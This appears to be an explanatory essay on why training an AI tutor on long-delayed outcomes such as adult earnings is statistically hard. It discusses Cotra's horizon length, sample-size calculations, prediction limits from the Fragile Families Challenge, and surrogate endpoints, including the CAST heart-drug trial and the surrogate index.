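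This is less of a problem in the older studies because the exposures they measured hardly changed. A class of 15 children in 1985 was much like a class of 15 today, and the DES that doctors prescribed in 1950 was the same compound they prescribed in 1965. So late feedback on an assistant will be most useful when it concerns something later versions still do. By 2054, people will have no use for a verdict on version 3.2, but they might still want to know whether it helps to make a child try a problem before showing the answer. To find out, the builders would need to have varied that one choice at random in 2026 and recorded which children got which treatment.

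### Cotra's effective horizon length

The cost of slow feedback also plays a part in a well-known forecast of AI progress. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. One of her quantities is the *effective horizon length*. Roughly, this is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, it may be about a second. For running a company, it could be years. Her formula is

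training cost = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of calculations the model does per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data that a model of that size needs. Since H multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive.

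She considers a model that learns to play a new video game as quickly as a person does. She sets the horizon at an hour, because a person needs hours to get good at a game, and assumes the model has about 3 billion parameters. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 calculations, which would cost $200 million. With a horizon of 28 years, the same formula puts the cost at about $50 trillion.

Cotra's argument for a horizon of years starts from the fact that people learn new skills from far less data than AI systems do. She thinks natural selection produced this ability, and a gene for faster learning spreads only if the animals that carry it have more surviving young. Each test of a change therefore takes about one generation, which for most of the relevant history meant months or years. She treats a horizon of this length as a naive starting point that could easily be too high. The starkest version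 is her "genome anchor", which supposes that a model might need only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and combines that small number with a horizon on the scale of a generation.

A human generation is about as long as the study assistant's 28-year feedback delay, so evolution is an example of improvement through feedback this slow. But according to Cotra, evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of generations, and the assistant's builders get only three corrections in a century.

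Her horizon is measured in subjective time, the time the experience would take a person. A computer can run through it much faster, and she imagines a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours. In her framework, a long horizon is mainly expensive, and money can buy more computers. Training on users' life-long outcomes is different because more money can't shorten the 28 years it takes a 12-year-old to reach 40.

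### How the forecast has fared

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her central estimate of the computation needed for training ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 calculations, depending on which horizon she chose. Her overall forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective written in 2026, judges that date no longer plausible, but mostly blames her assumption about algorithmic progress rather than the horizon. She had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. When an analyst put updated figures into a successor to her model, the forecast moved to 2030.

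The retrospective also argues that her choice of horizons made little difference, because the high and low guesses roughly cancelled out and left an average near the most plausible horizon, hours to days. This argument is only about her average, so it doesn't show that learning from slow feedback takes little compute.

The evidence on how far quick feedback can take a model has changed since 2020. Developers still rely largely on quick feedback, yet their models can now do tasks that would take a person many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

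This counts against the idea that a model can only learn year-long work from year-long feedback, but it is weaker evidence about the study assistant. When a model finishes a 16-hour programming job, someone can run the program to see whether it works, but no one can check at the end of a year of tutoring how much the child will go on to earn.

### Learning that doesn't have to wait

People who are 40 in 2026 were 12 in 1998, and many of their school and tax records already exist. The builders of an AI tutor can use these records today to see how exam results, attendance or behaviour at 13 were related to later pay. They can also use the results of experiments on class size and preschool, as can a language model if those results were in its training data. None of those children had an AI tutor, so the records can't show what effects one has. They can only suggest which early effects would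 be worth having, and family wealth may explain part of the link between early results and later pay.

Some algorithms act on early signs before the final outcome is known. Human raters can also bring some knowledge of long-term effects into training. Cotra points out that small children mostly work for adults' immediate approval, and adults approve of homework and brushing teeth, whose benefits come much later. A rater could likewise reward a study assistant for behavior that should help the student years from now. This works best where the rater's judgment is right. Adults know that brushing matters because other people have already had cavities, but nobody has yet watched a generation grow up with AI tutors, so raters lack that kind of evidence about study assistants.

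A model can also transfer skills from fast tasks to slow ones. A good study assistant can learn most of the skills it needs from feedback that arrives within minutes, including writing clear English, doing arithmetic correctly and spotting the step where a pupil went wrong. Cotra describes a bot that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. By her figures, a match lasts about 20 minutes, but the bot learned to play very well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its skill in quick fights made up for its mediocre strategy across the whole game. An assistant trained on quick feedback might likewise be excellent at explaining fractions but mediocre at judging when a child should struggle alone.

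That remaining judgment may not need much long-delayed feedback. In another of Cotra's examples, a simulated creature has to learn both how to control a complicated body and whether to walk left or right, and only the direction affects a reward that comes 10,000 steps later. Learning to walk takes a great deal of practice, but the feedback on it is quick. The creature needs the late reward only to learn which direction to go, so the average horizon of the whole problem can be short. Whether to give a child a hint or the answer first might be a similarly simple choice. But Cotra's creature gets its reward every time it keeps going left, whereas earnings at 40 are so noisy that learning even this one choice could take data from a very large number of children.

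## How many people does it take to see a life-long effect?

The builders can estimate how many people they need before they give the assistant to anyone. The number depends on how much earnings vary from person to person, how small an effect the builders care about, and how often they are willing to be wrong.

Suppose earnings at 40 average $60,000, and their *standard deviation*, the usual measure of spread, is also $60,000. A spread that wide is plausible because some people earn nothing and a few earn many times the average. The average for n people varies less by chance than one person's earnings do, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The builders would compare two such averages, one for n children who got the assistant and one for n children who didn't. Both averages contain chance error, so the standard error of their difference is larger, at the standard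 deviation times √(2/n).

If the assistant does nothing, chance will put the difference more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only 5% of experiments. Researchers usually take a difference that large as evidence of a real effect. But a real effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because luck lowers an estimate as often as it raises one. For the experiment to detect the effect 80% of the time, the effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. (The 80% is the experiment's *power*. One time in five, the builders would still miss a real effect.) Let d be the effect divided by the standard deviation of earnings. Setting the effect equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

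n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 2 at the front comes from having two groups. The formula divides by the square of d, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

An assistant that raises earnings by 1% adds $600 a year, which makes d = 0.01. To detect this effect, the builders need about 157,000 children in each group, or 314,000 in all. A 1% effect is not an especially pessimistic assumption, given that a much better kindergarten classroom in Project STAR raised earnings by about 3%. An experiment that split STAR's 11,571 pupils into two equal groups could reliably detect only effects of about 5% or more. To detect the $100 difference between versions A and B in the regret example, the builders would need 5.6 million children per group.

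### Unused assistants and extra versions

These figures assume that every child offered the assistant uses it. If only half do, the average effect across the group falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of children needed per group quadruples to about 627,000. Uptake this low is realistic, since fewer than half the families offered a restricted voucher in Moving to Opportunity used it, and a voucher is worth more to a family than a homework program.

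Children choose whether to open the assistant, so comparing only those who did with the whole control group would reintroduce the advantage of keener children, which random assignment had removed. Researchers can instead divide the estimated effect of the offer by the share of offered children who used the assistant. If the offer does nothing for the children who didn't use it, this gives the effect on those who did. The division magnifies the effect and the chance error equally, so it doesn't reduce the number of children needed.

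Testing more versions costs more too. If the builders compare 20 useless versions with a control group, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they should expect about one false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% by 20. Each version then has to pass a 0.25% test, which moves the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to just over 3. The builders now need about 299,000 children per group, and with 21 groups that makes 6.3 million. (Even then, the version that looks best will probably look better than it is.)

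The builders may also have to assign whole schools instead of individual pupils, because friends share software. Pupils at one school have similar families and enter the same local job market, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred pupils from different towns. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the correlation between schoolmates' later earnings. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.02, the study needs about three times as many pupils.

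### Thirty-five cents against seventy-five dollars

Advertisers have faced this problem even with millions of people and a wait of only a few weeks. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on advertisements. The experiments randomly assigned people to see a campaign or not, and for the retailers, the researchers could match those people to their purchases, including those made in shops.

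A typical campaign for a retailer cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return at the retailer's usual profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales over the period were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75, because people rarely shop at any one chain and spend a lot when they do. So d is 0.0047, and the formula above gives about 720,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect a 25% return 74% of the time, even with a more lenient test.

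Most of the 25 experiments were much larger than that, but many were still too small. Only ten could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median uncertainty range for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

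Earnings are less erratic than sales at one shop. If their standard deviation equals their mean, a rise of half a percent in earnings is about as hard to detect as a 5% rise in these retailers' sales. But advertising is so cheap that a campaign can pay for itself with an effect too small to measure, and the same can be true of the study assistant. Suppose a year of the assistant costs $100 per child and adds $10 a year to earnings over a forty-year career. The total gain is $400, which may make it a good bargain even though most of the money arrives late. To detect a $10 effect at age 40, the builders would need more than 560 million children per group, several times the number of 12-year-olds in the world.

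Analysing a company's whole user base without an experiment could easily be worse, as Lewis and Rao show. They imagine an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10% more likely to buy, which they call a very modest degree of targeting, that difference would be about 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. Statistical controls would have to remove the difference almost perfectly for the company to measure that effect.

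The study assistant has the same problem. In an experiment with two equal groups, the assistant accounts for d²/4 of the variation in earnings, or 0.0025% for a 1% effect. Parents' wealth surely accounts for far more. If children from richer homes are even slightly more likely to use the assistant, and the controls miss a little of the difference, the error could be larger than the effect. Having 100 million users would make the company's estimate very precise, but it would not remove this error.

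### Would better prediction remove the noise?

Only the variation that the builders can't predict counts as noise. If they predicted from a girl's family and school records at 11 that she would earn $75,000 at 40, they could compare her actual earnings with $75,000 instead of the general average, and only the difference would count as noise. The usual score for such forecasts is *R²*, the share of the variation they explain. An *R²* of 0 means the forecasts are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. Using the forecasts, the experiment needs (1 − *R²*) times as many people as it would without them.

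The largest public test of such forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine and drawn from interviews with parents, teachers and the children. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The organisers gave them the answers for half the families and scored them on the other half, so nobody could do well just by fitting a model to the answers they had been given.

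Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much. (The 0.05 scores are hard to compare, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, because three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events and some were much rarer than others. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had a caregiver who had been laid off.)

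If the builders could predict earnings at 40 as well as the best team predicted grades, with an R² of 0.2, they would need about 125,000 people per group instead of 157,000, a reduction of only 20%. With an R² of 0.05, they would still need 149,000. They would need an R² of 0.9 to cut the sample to a tenth of its original size.

The assistant's builders would also face a harder task than the Challenge's contestants. The contestants predicted six years ahead, from age nine to 15, and could learn from other children of the same age in the same study. The builders would have to predict 28 years ahead and learn from an older generation.

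### Why identical records lead to different lives

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below the best model's prediction. One boy, called Charles in the paper, attended an online school. He usually worked upstairs where his parents could see him, but in the term when the study recorded his grades he was working in the basement and often playing video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he reported 1.75. His mother stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

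No survey at age nine could have recorded that basement. Lundberg and colleagues call the resulting error *irreducible* because people with identical records still have different outcomes, so no method can predict them all from those records. Some of the error comes from later events, such as the death of a girl's father. Some comes from things researchers could have measured but didn't, like the elderly neighbour who got another girl ready for school each morning. Coarse measurement adds more error. One girl answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the interview revealed fights and calls to the police.

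The rest is *learning error*, the error in researchers' estimates of the average outcome for people with a given record. Adding more people to the data would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more facts about each person could reduce irreducible error, but it would make learning harder because fewer people would share the same record. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

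Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions where the gap is very short, or where a past value of the outcome is a good guide to its future value. Earnings at 39 probably predict earnings at 40 rather well. But a 12-year-old has no earnings. The builders can't use her pay at 39 as a control either, since the assistant may have changed it, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect they want to measure. (Using later measurements to forecast the outcome is a different method, which can improve precision but needs stronger assumptions.)

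*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the Challenge can't show that lives are unpredictable in principle, since larger samples and more informative data might allow better predictions, and some life outcomes appear to be much more predictable than others. It accepts that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) supports this narrower claim. It tested hundreds of outcomes and found that predictability could be low across many areas of life, with little gain from machine learning over a simple procedure.

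The more hopeful case is *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023), which used Danish national registers with dated records of jobs, salaries, addresses and diagnoses for about 6 million people. It turned each life from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of events, like words in a text, and trained a model of the kind used for language on them. The model predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the other methods tested in the paper.

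That's a real improvement, and it suggests that detailed records can beat surveys for some purposes, but it is less encouraging for the study assistant than it first looks. The measure behaves much like a correlation, and the square of 0.41 is about 0.17, so on a rough conversion the Danish model explained no more of the variation than the best entries in the Challenge did. The outcomes differ too much for this comparison to be reliable. The model also used eight years of recent adult history to predict only four years ahead. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) is a warning that complete registers don't make every life event predictable.

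As Lundberg and colleagues note, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ enormously. Moving to Opportunity detected an effect on young children's earnings, although nobody could have predicted which children would benefit. Unpredictability does raise the number of people an experiment needs, and current forecasting methods can do little to reduce it.

### People who disappear from the records

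In 2054, the builders would need to find the earnings of 157,000 people in each group. If they had lost track of a third of the children by then, they would have had to start with about 235,000 per group.

The problem is larger if the assistant affects who goes missing from the data. Suppose it has no effect on anyone's earnings, so both groups average $60,000 at 40. But it makes children slightly more interested in studying abroad, so 6% of its users have emigrated by 40, compared with 5% of the control group. Emigrants earn $90,000 on average and don't appear in the national tax records. Among those who stayed, the control group averages about $58,420 and the assistant's group about $58,090. The assistant would seem to have cost its users more than $300 a year, over half the size of the effect the experiment was designed to find. Recruiting more children wouldn't remove this bias.

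Even Denmark's registers lose people this way. Savcisens and colleagues had to use a special training method because the outcomes of people who had emigrated or gone missing were unknown. Surveys tend to have more gaps, and the gaps differ from person to person. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays from a study of people born in Britain in 1958. Restricting the analysis to people with full information on every key variable left 1,618. The findings held up in this group, but prediction accuracy varied more.

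The builders must also match each child's account to the right tax record 28 years later, when the child's surname may have changed. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues did this for almost all of Project STAR's pupils, but that was a school experiment with proper records. A consumer app may have only a nickname and an old email address for many of its accounts.

Wrong links increase the number of children needed more than missing links do. If 10% of links are missing at random, the builders need 11% more children. If 10% of links lead to strangers, those strangers' earnings contain no effect of the assistant, so the measured effect shrinks by 10% and the builders need 23% more children. This is because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect. The same rule applies when some children don't use the assistant.

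| Change to the basic experiment | Children per group |
|---|---|
| None (1% effect, everyone uses it, no losses) | 157,000 |
| Earlier records explain 20% of the variation | 125,000 |
| 10% of links lead to the wrong person | 194,000 |
| A third of the children go missing at random | 235,000 |
| 20 versions against one control group | 299,000 |
| Half the children never use it | 627,000 |

These factors multiply. If half the children use the assistant, the builders lose track of a third, and earlier records explain 20% of the variation in outcomes, the builders need about 750,000 children per group to test a single version.

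### One outcome, a thousand hints

The builders would learn from all of this whether the assistant as a whole had helped. Training also requires *credit assignment*, working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. Over the year, the assistant might decide a thousand times whether to give a child a hint or the full answer, but the builders get only one number per child, twenty-eight years later.

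Suppose that always giving hints instead of answers would raise earnings by 1%, and that every hint contributes equally. Each hint would then raise earnings by 60 cents a year. To measure the effect of one hint, such as the one about fractions on 3 March, the builders would need about 157 billion children per group, which is more people than have ever lived.

Measuring the effect of hints in general is far easier, but the number of children needed depends on how the builders randomise. If the assistant flips a coin on each of the thousand occasions, almost every child gets between about 470 and 530 hints. The children then hardly differ in how many hints they get, so the experiment needs 314 million of them. If the builders instead flip one coin per child and stick to the result all year, half the children get a thousand hints and the others get none, and the experiment needs only 314,000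 children. Flipping a coin on each occasion is sensible when each occasion quickly brings its own result, but it takes a thousand times as many children when all thousand occasions share one outcome.

The builders can learn more from the same children by flipping a separate coin for each choice. For each child, they might flip one coin to choose between hints and answers, another to choose between harder and easier problems, and a third to choose whether the assistant praises effort. Each child then takes part in all three comparisons. This works well if the choices don't interact much. With a correction for multiple tests, it might work for ten or twenty broad choices, but it can't cover all the details of what a language model writes.

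Reinforcing whatever came before high earnings would do none of this, and would reward good and bad advice alike. With enough children the mistakes would cancel out, since the bad advice would also appear in the records of people who earned little, but this would take a number of children in the enormous range given above.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a training signal from outcomes that arrive after a conversation ends. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, after checking that the scores correlate with outcomes that matter. A more demanding option is a *value model*, which predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. If the prediction rises after a reply, that reply gets some credit immediately. The most demanding is to compare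 whole histories and prefer those that ended well. This avoids dividing credit among individual replies, but requires collecting outcomes over time.

A value model can assign credit without changing which policy is best. Training rewards each rise in the model's prediction and penalises each fall, and over a whole history the intermediate rises and falls cancel. Anderson and colleagues note that this helps with credit assignment but not with deciding what the assistant should aim for.

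A value model seems reasonable for outcomes a few weeks away. For earnings at 40, it would have to detect 60-cent changes in a quantity that the best available methods would probably predict with errors of tens of thousands of dollars. It would also need training data from people who have already reached 40, and their records contain no conversations with an assistant.

### What platforms and registers can supply

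A large platform can enrol enough children. With a million new 12-year-olds a year, it could fill two groups of 157,000 in about four months, or enrol the 1.5 million children needed for the less tidy experiment in a year and a half. It can also randomise easily, keep each child on one version, and record exactly what the assistant said. But it has no data on what its former users earn, and it loses track of most of them when they close their accounts.

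A national register keeps tracking people after they have forgotten the assistant, and records everyone's income in the same way, whichever version they used. But the size of the country limits the sample. Denmark has about 6 million people, of whom perhaps 70,000 are 12, so two groups of 157,000 would require every Danish child from four or five successive school years. A register also has no data on hints and answers, and can't be used to assign them at random.

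Lundberg and colleagues expect company and government data to cover far more people and include more facts about each, but caution that those facts may be less predictive than answers to good survey questions. Someone also has to link the company data to the government data. For the 2026 assistant, that would mean recording which version each child was assigned, along with an identifier that a tax office could still recognise in 2054, and getting the family's consent.

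## When can a short-term measure stand in for the later outcome?

The builders could avoid most of the wait and most of the lost records by ending the study with a test of the children at 13, but they would have to know that the test captures the assistant's full effect on earnings at 40. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a short-term measure captures the full effect on a later outcome. In most later work, researchers either build on his condition or dispute it.

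Take two children from similar families who get the same score at 13, and suppose that only one of them used the assistant. Prentice's condition holds if knowing which child used it doesn't help anyone predict what the two will earn. In symbols,

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Here Y is the long-run outcome, W is 1 for a child who had the exposure and 0 for one who didn't, S is the short-term measure, or proxy, and X is the child's background. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Prentice's version used only S, and later authors added X. A proxy that meets the condition is called a *surrogate*, because the exposure's whole effect on the outcome passes through it. Buyse (2008) lists three requirements in Prentice's approach: the treatment must change the proxy, the proxy must be related to the outcome, and the proxy must fully capture the treatment's effect on the outcome. Researchers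 can usually check the first two quickly, but the third is much harder to establish.

A short-term measure can be correlated with the later outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it. Children who do well in maths at 13 surely earn more at 40, on average. But if a school leaks the exam questions, scores go up while nobody learns more maths and earnings stay the same. Of two children who score 70, the one who saw the questions is probably weaker at maths and will probably earn less. Knowing who saw the questions therefore helps predict earnings even among children with the same score, so Prentice's condition fails. The same exam might still be a good surrogate when the exposure is a better teacher. A measure is a surrogate only for a particular exposure, and we can't assume it will work for a new one just because it has long predicted earnings.

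If a short-term measure is a good surrogate, a program that doesn't change it shouldn't change the later outcome either. Boston's preschools raised college attendance without clearly changing state test scores, so most of the effect must have come through something other than those scores.

### Drugs that steadied the heart

Many people have extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors in the 1980s knew that these were associated with a higher risk of death. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

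The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs worked on the short-term measure for everyone in it. It then assigned the patients at random to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for the two drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

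| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs suppressed mild irregular beats, but more of the patients taking them died of irregular rhythms, the deaths the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers couldn't explain why. Tracking more early warning signs wouldn't have helped much either, because fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups.

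The trial's organisers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. According to a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors then made a similar mistake in the other direction by applying the result to people with other kinds of heart disease. The trial had enrolled only people with frequent extra beats after a recent heart attack. The review accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like these, but finds no direct evidence to support it for many of the others.

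### How two good steps can make a bad one

Chen, Geng and Jia named this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the proxy meets the usual statistical criteria and improving it improves the outcome on average. So we can't infer whether a treatment helps or harms just from the direction of its effect on the proxy and the direction of the proxy's effect on the outcome. This is a serious fault because, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) argues, a surrogate should at least give the correct sign of the treatment's effect.

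In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described the conditions under which the paradox can occur. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a paper about using eye scans to track brain disease, turns those conditions into questions to ask about a proposed proxy.

A treatment might improve the short-term measure but harm the later outcome in a separate way. The study assistant, for example, might raise children's maths scores while making them less willing to work alone. If the lost persistence lowers their earnings by more than the better maths raises them, they will earn less overall. Something like this probably happened with the heart drugs, whatever the mechanism was.

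A proxy can mislead when it shares a common cause with the outcome. Suppose that 13-year-olds who do more homework earn more later, but only because ambitious parents both insist on homework and pay for university. Suppose also that the extra homework does a little harm by costing the children sleep. An assistant that gets children to do more homework would then improve the proxy and lower their earnings, even if it affected earnings only through homework. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* lists common causes among the main weaknesses of Prentice's approach. Comparing people who happen to have the same proxy value is different from setting the proxy to that value in an experiment.

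A short-term measure may mislead when the treatment changes it mostly in people whose later outcome doesn't depend on that change. Suppose an exam mark affects earnings only by determining whether a pupil reaches the pass mark of 50, and passing adds $5,000 to a pupil's annual earnings. An assistant adds 10 marks for half the pupils, all of whom would have passed anyway, but confuses another 5%, who drop from 52 to 48. The average mark rises by 4.8, but average earnings fall by $250 a year because 5% of the pupils now fail who would have passed.

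Prentice's condition holds in the exam example, because once a child's mark is known, whether she used the assistant makes no difference to her expected earnings. The mistake was to look only at the average mark. Forecasting each child's earnings from her own mark and then averaging the forecasts would have given the right answer of minus $250.

The proxy is more trustworthy if the answer to each question is "probably not", though according to the paper on eye scans, this is a subjective judgment. If the study assistant is judged by a maths score, none of the answers is reassuring. Families affect both maths and earnings, the value of an extra mark surely varies from child to child, and experiments have found that people gave up sooner after AI help was taken away.

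### Forecasting earnings from several measures at once

A single short-term measure leaves a lot out, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one forecast of the later outcome. The method needs two datasets.

| Data | Background | Had the assistant? | Measures at 13 | Earnings at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on children aged 12 in 2026 | Known | Known | Known in 2027 | Unknown until 2054 |
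| Records of people aged 40 in 2026 | Known | Not recorded | Known since 1999 | Known |

The builders would go through these steps.

1. In the older records, they work out how earnings at 40 depend on background and on the measures at 13. The resulting formula is the *surrogate index*, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], which is the average earnings of people with measures s and background x.
2. They apply the formula to every child in the experiment, which gives each one a predicted income.
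3. They subtract the average prediction for the children without the assistant from the average for the children with it. The result is the estimated effect on earnings at 40.

If the formula is a simple weighted sum, the last two steps reduce to a multiplication. Suppose the assistant raises maths by 0.2 units and attendance by 0.1 units, and that in the older records a unit of maths is worth $1,000 a year and a unit of attendance $500. The estimate is

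0.2 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $500 = $250

The weights come from the data, which is better than the usual practice of deciding by intuition which results matter.

Athey and colleagues also describe a version that works by matching, which may be the easiest way to see what the method does. Take a girl who used the assistant, and find a child in the control group with a similar background. Then look through the older records for the girl's double, someone who had the same background and the same measures at 13, and for the other child's double as well. The difference between what the two doubles earn at 40 is the estimated effect on the girl. Repeating this for every child and averaging gives the effect of the assistant. (Another version combines the earnings formula with estimates of how likely each person was to be in each group, and it stays correct if either set of estimates is right.)

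For any of these versions to give the true effect, three assumptions have to hold.

*Unconfounded assignment* means that, among children with the same background, who gets the assistant is unrelated to how they would turn out with or without it. In symbols, W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, where S(1) and S(0) are a child's short-term measures with and without the assistant. Random assignment guarantees this.

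*Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition applied to all the measures together. The set can meet it even if no single measure does. For instance, education may raise pay through maths, language and social skills, and a researcher who measures only maths will miss the effect that comes through the other two.

*Comparability* means that the measures are related to earnings in the same way in both sets of data. If P records which set a person belongs to, the assumption is P ⊥ Y | S, X. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work relied on this assumption without stating it. Comparability also requires that every combination of measures found in the experiment appears in the older data. Pupils who hand in nearly perfect homework but can do hardly any of it alone must have been rare in 1999, and may be common among children with an AI tutor. The older records would then contain few or no pupils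 who match them.

Using more measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Suppose a shop's past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked on them often went on to buy. If the shop switches to clickbait, clicks will rise but sales won't, so an index based on clicks alone will wrongly predict more sales. Adding the time people spend on the site after clicking should remove much of the error, because people who click by mistake soon leave. Similarly, it is harder for teachers to teach to several different tests than to one.

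### More precise than the real outcome

It might seem that a forecast of earnings must be a poorer guide than earnings themselves. But if the assumptions hold and the older records are plentiful, the forecast gives a more precise estimate of the treatment effect. The variation in earnings has two parts:

variation in earnings = variation in predicted earnings + variation the prediction misses

The prediction doesn't capture the variation in earnings that comes from lucky first jobs and divorces. This variation is noise that makes the assistant's effect harder to detect in an experiment that waits for actual earnings. Using predicted earnings leaves that noise out.

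The builders needed about 157,000 children per group to detect a 1% effect using actual earnings. If measures at age 13 explain 20% of the variation in earnings, the builders would need only about 31,000 per group using earnings predicted from those measures, because predicted earnings have a fifth of the variance.

There is something odd about this, though. If the measures explained only 5% of the variation, the same calculation would give fewer than 8,000 children, so a worse forecast seems to make a better experiment. The explanation is that most of the saving comes from the assumption, and the measures contribute less than they appear to. Surrogacy implies that the assistant has no effect on anything the forecast misses. The more the forecast misses, the more noise that assumption removes, and the more there is to go wrong if it's false. (Forecasts from information collected before the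 assistant don't need surrogacy, and with those a better forecast always helps.)

Statisticians argued over surrogate outcomes long before anyone used them for earnings. In 1996 Day and Duffy calculated that a trial of breast cancer screening would get almost three times as much information from predictors of death as from the deaths themselves. Begg and Leung replied in 2000, in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, that the calculation was correct but the strategy was flawed. They attributed the flaw to Prentice's criterion. Their suspicion seems sensible, because if a forecast of deaths appears to contain more information than a count of deaths, the extra must have come from an assumption.

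Researchers who accept the assumption can also use fewer participants if they design the experiment around the index. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, considers a shop that gives coupons to new customers and wants to know how much they will buy in the long run. His method recruits more of the customers whose predicted long-run spending varies most, and gives coupons to more of them if coupons make it vary more. In a simulation, this reduced the variance of the estimated long-run effect by 13.1%. Designing the same experiment around immediate purchases raised the variance by 9.8%, because the customers whose first purchases varied most were not the ones whose later purchases did. A design like this makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate will still be wrong if coupons have an effect that the index misses.

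### A path worth minus $400

Suppose the assistant also makes children less persistent, that nobody measures persistence, and that this costs them $400 a year at 40. The index still predicts a gain of $250. The true effect is

$250 − $400 = −$150

so the builders would release a harmful assistant believing that it helped. This is the surrogate paradox with a separate harmful path, and neither a larger experiment nor a better formula for the index would reveal it.

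Athey and colleagues work out the size of the error in general. If surrogacy fails but the other assumptions hold,

true effect − estimate = average of (G × V)

G is the difference in expected earnings between children with and without the assistant who have the same background and the same measures at 13. Under surrogacy it would be zero, and here it is −$400. V is a weight:

V = ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))]

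where ρ(X) is the chance that a child with background X got the assistant, and ρ(S, X) is the same chance once her measures at 13 are also known. If a coin decided who got it, ρ(X) is one half. Gains of 0.2 and 0.1 units are too small to give away which children had the assistant, so ρ(S, X) is also close to one half for most children and V is close to 1. Practically the whole $400 ends up as error.

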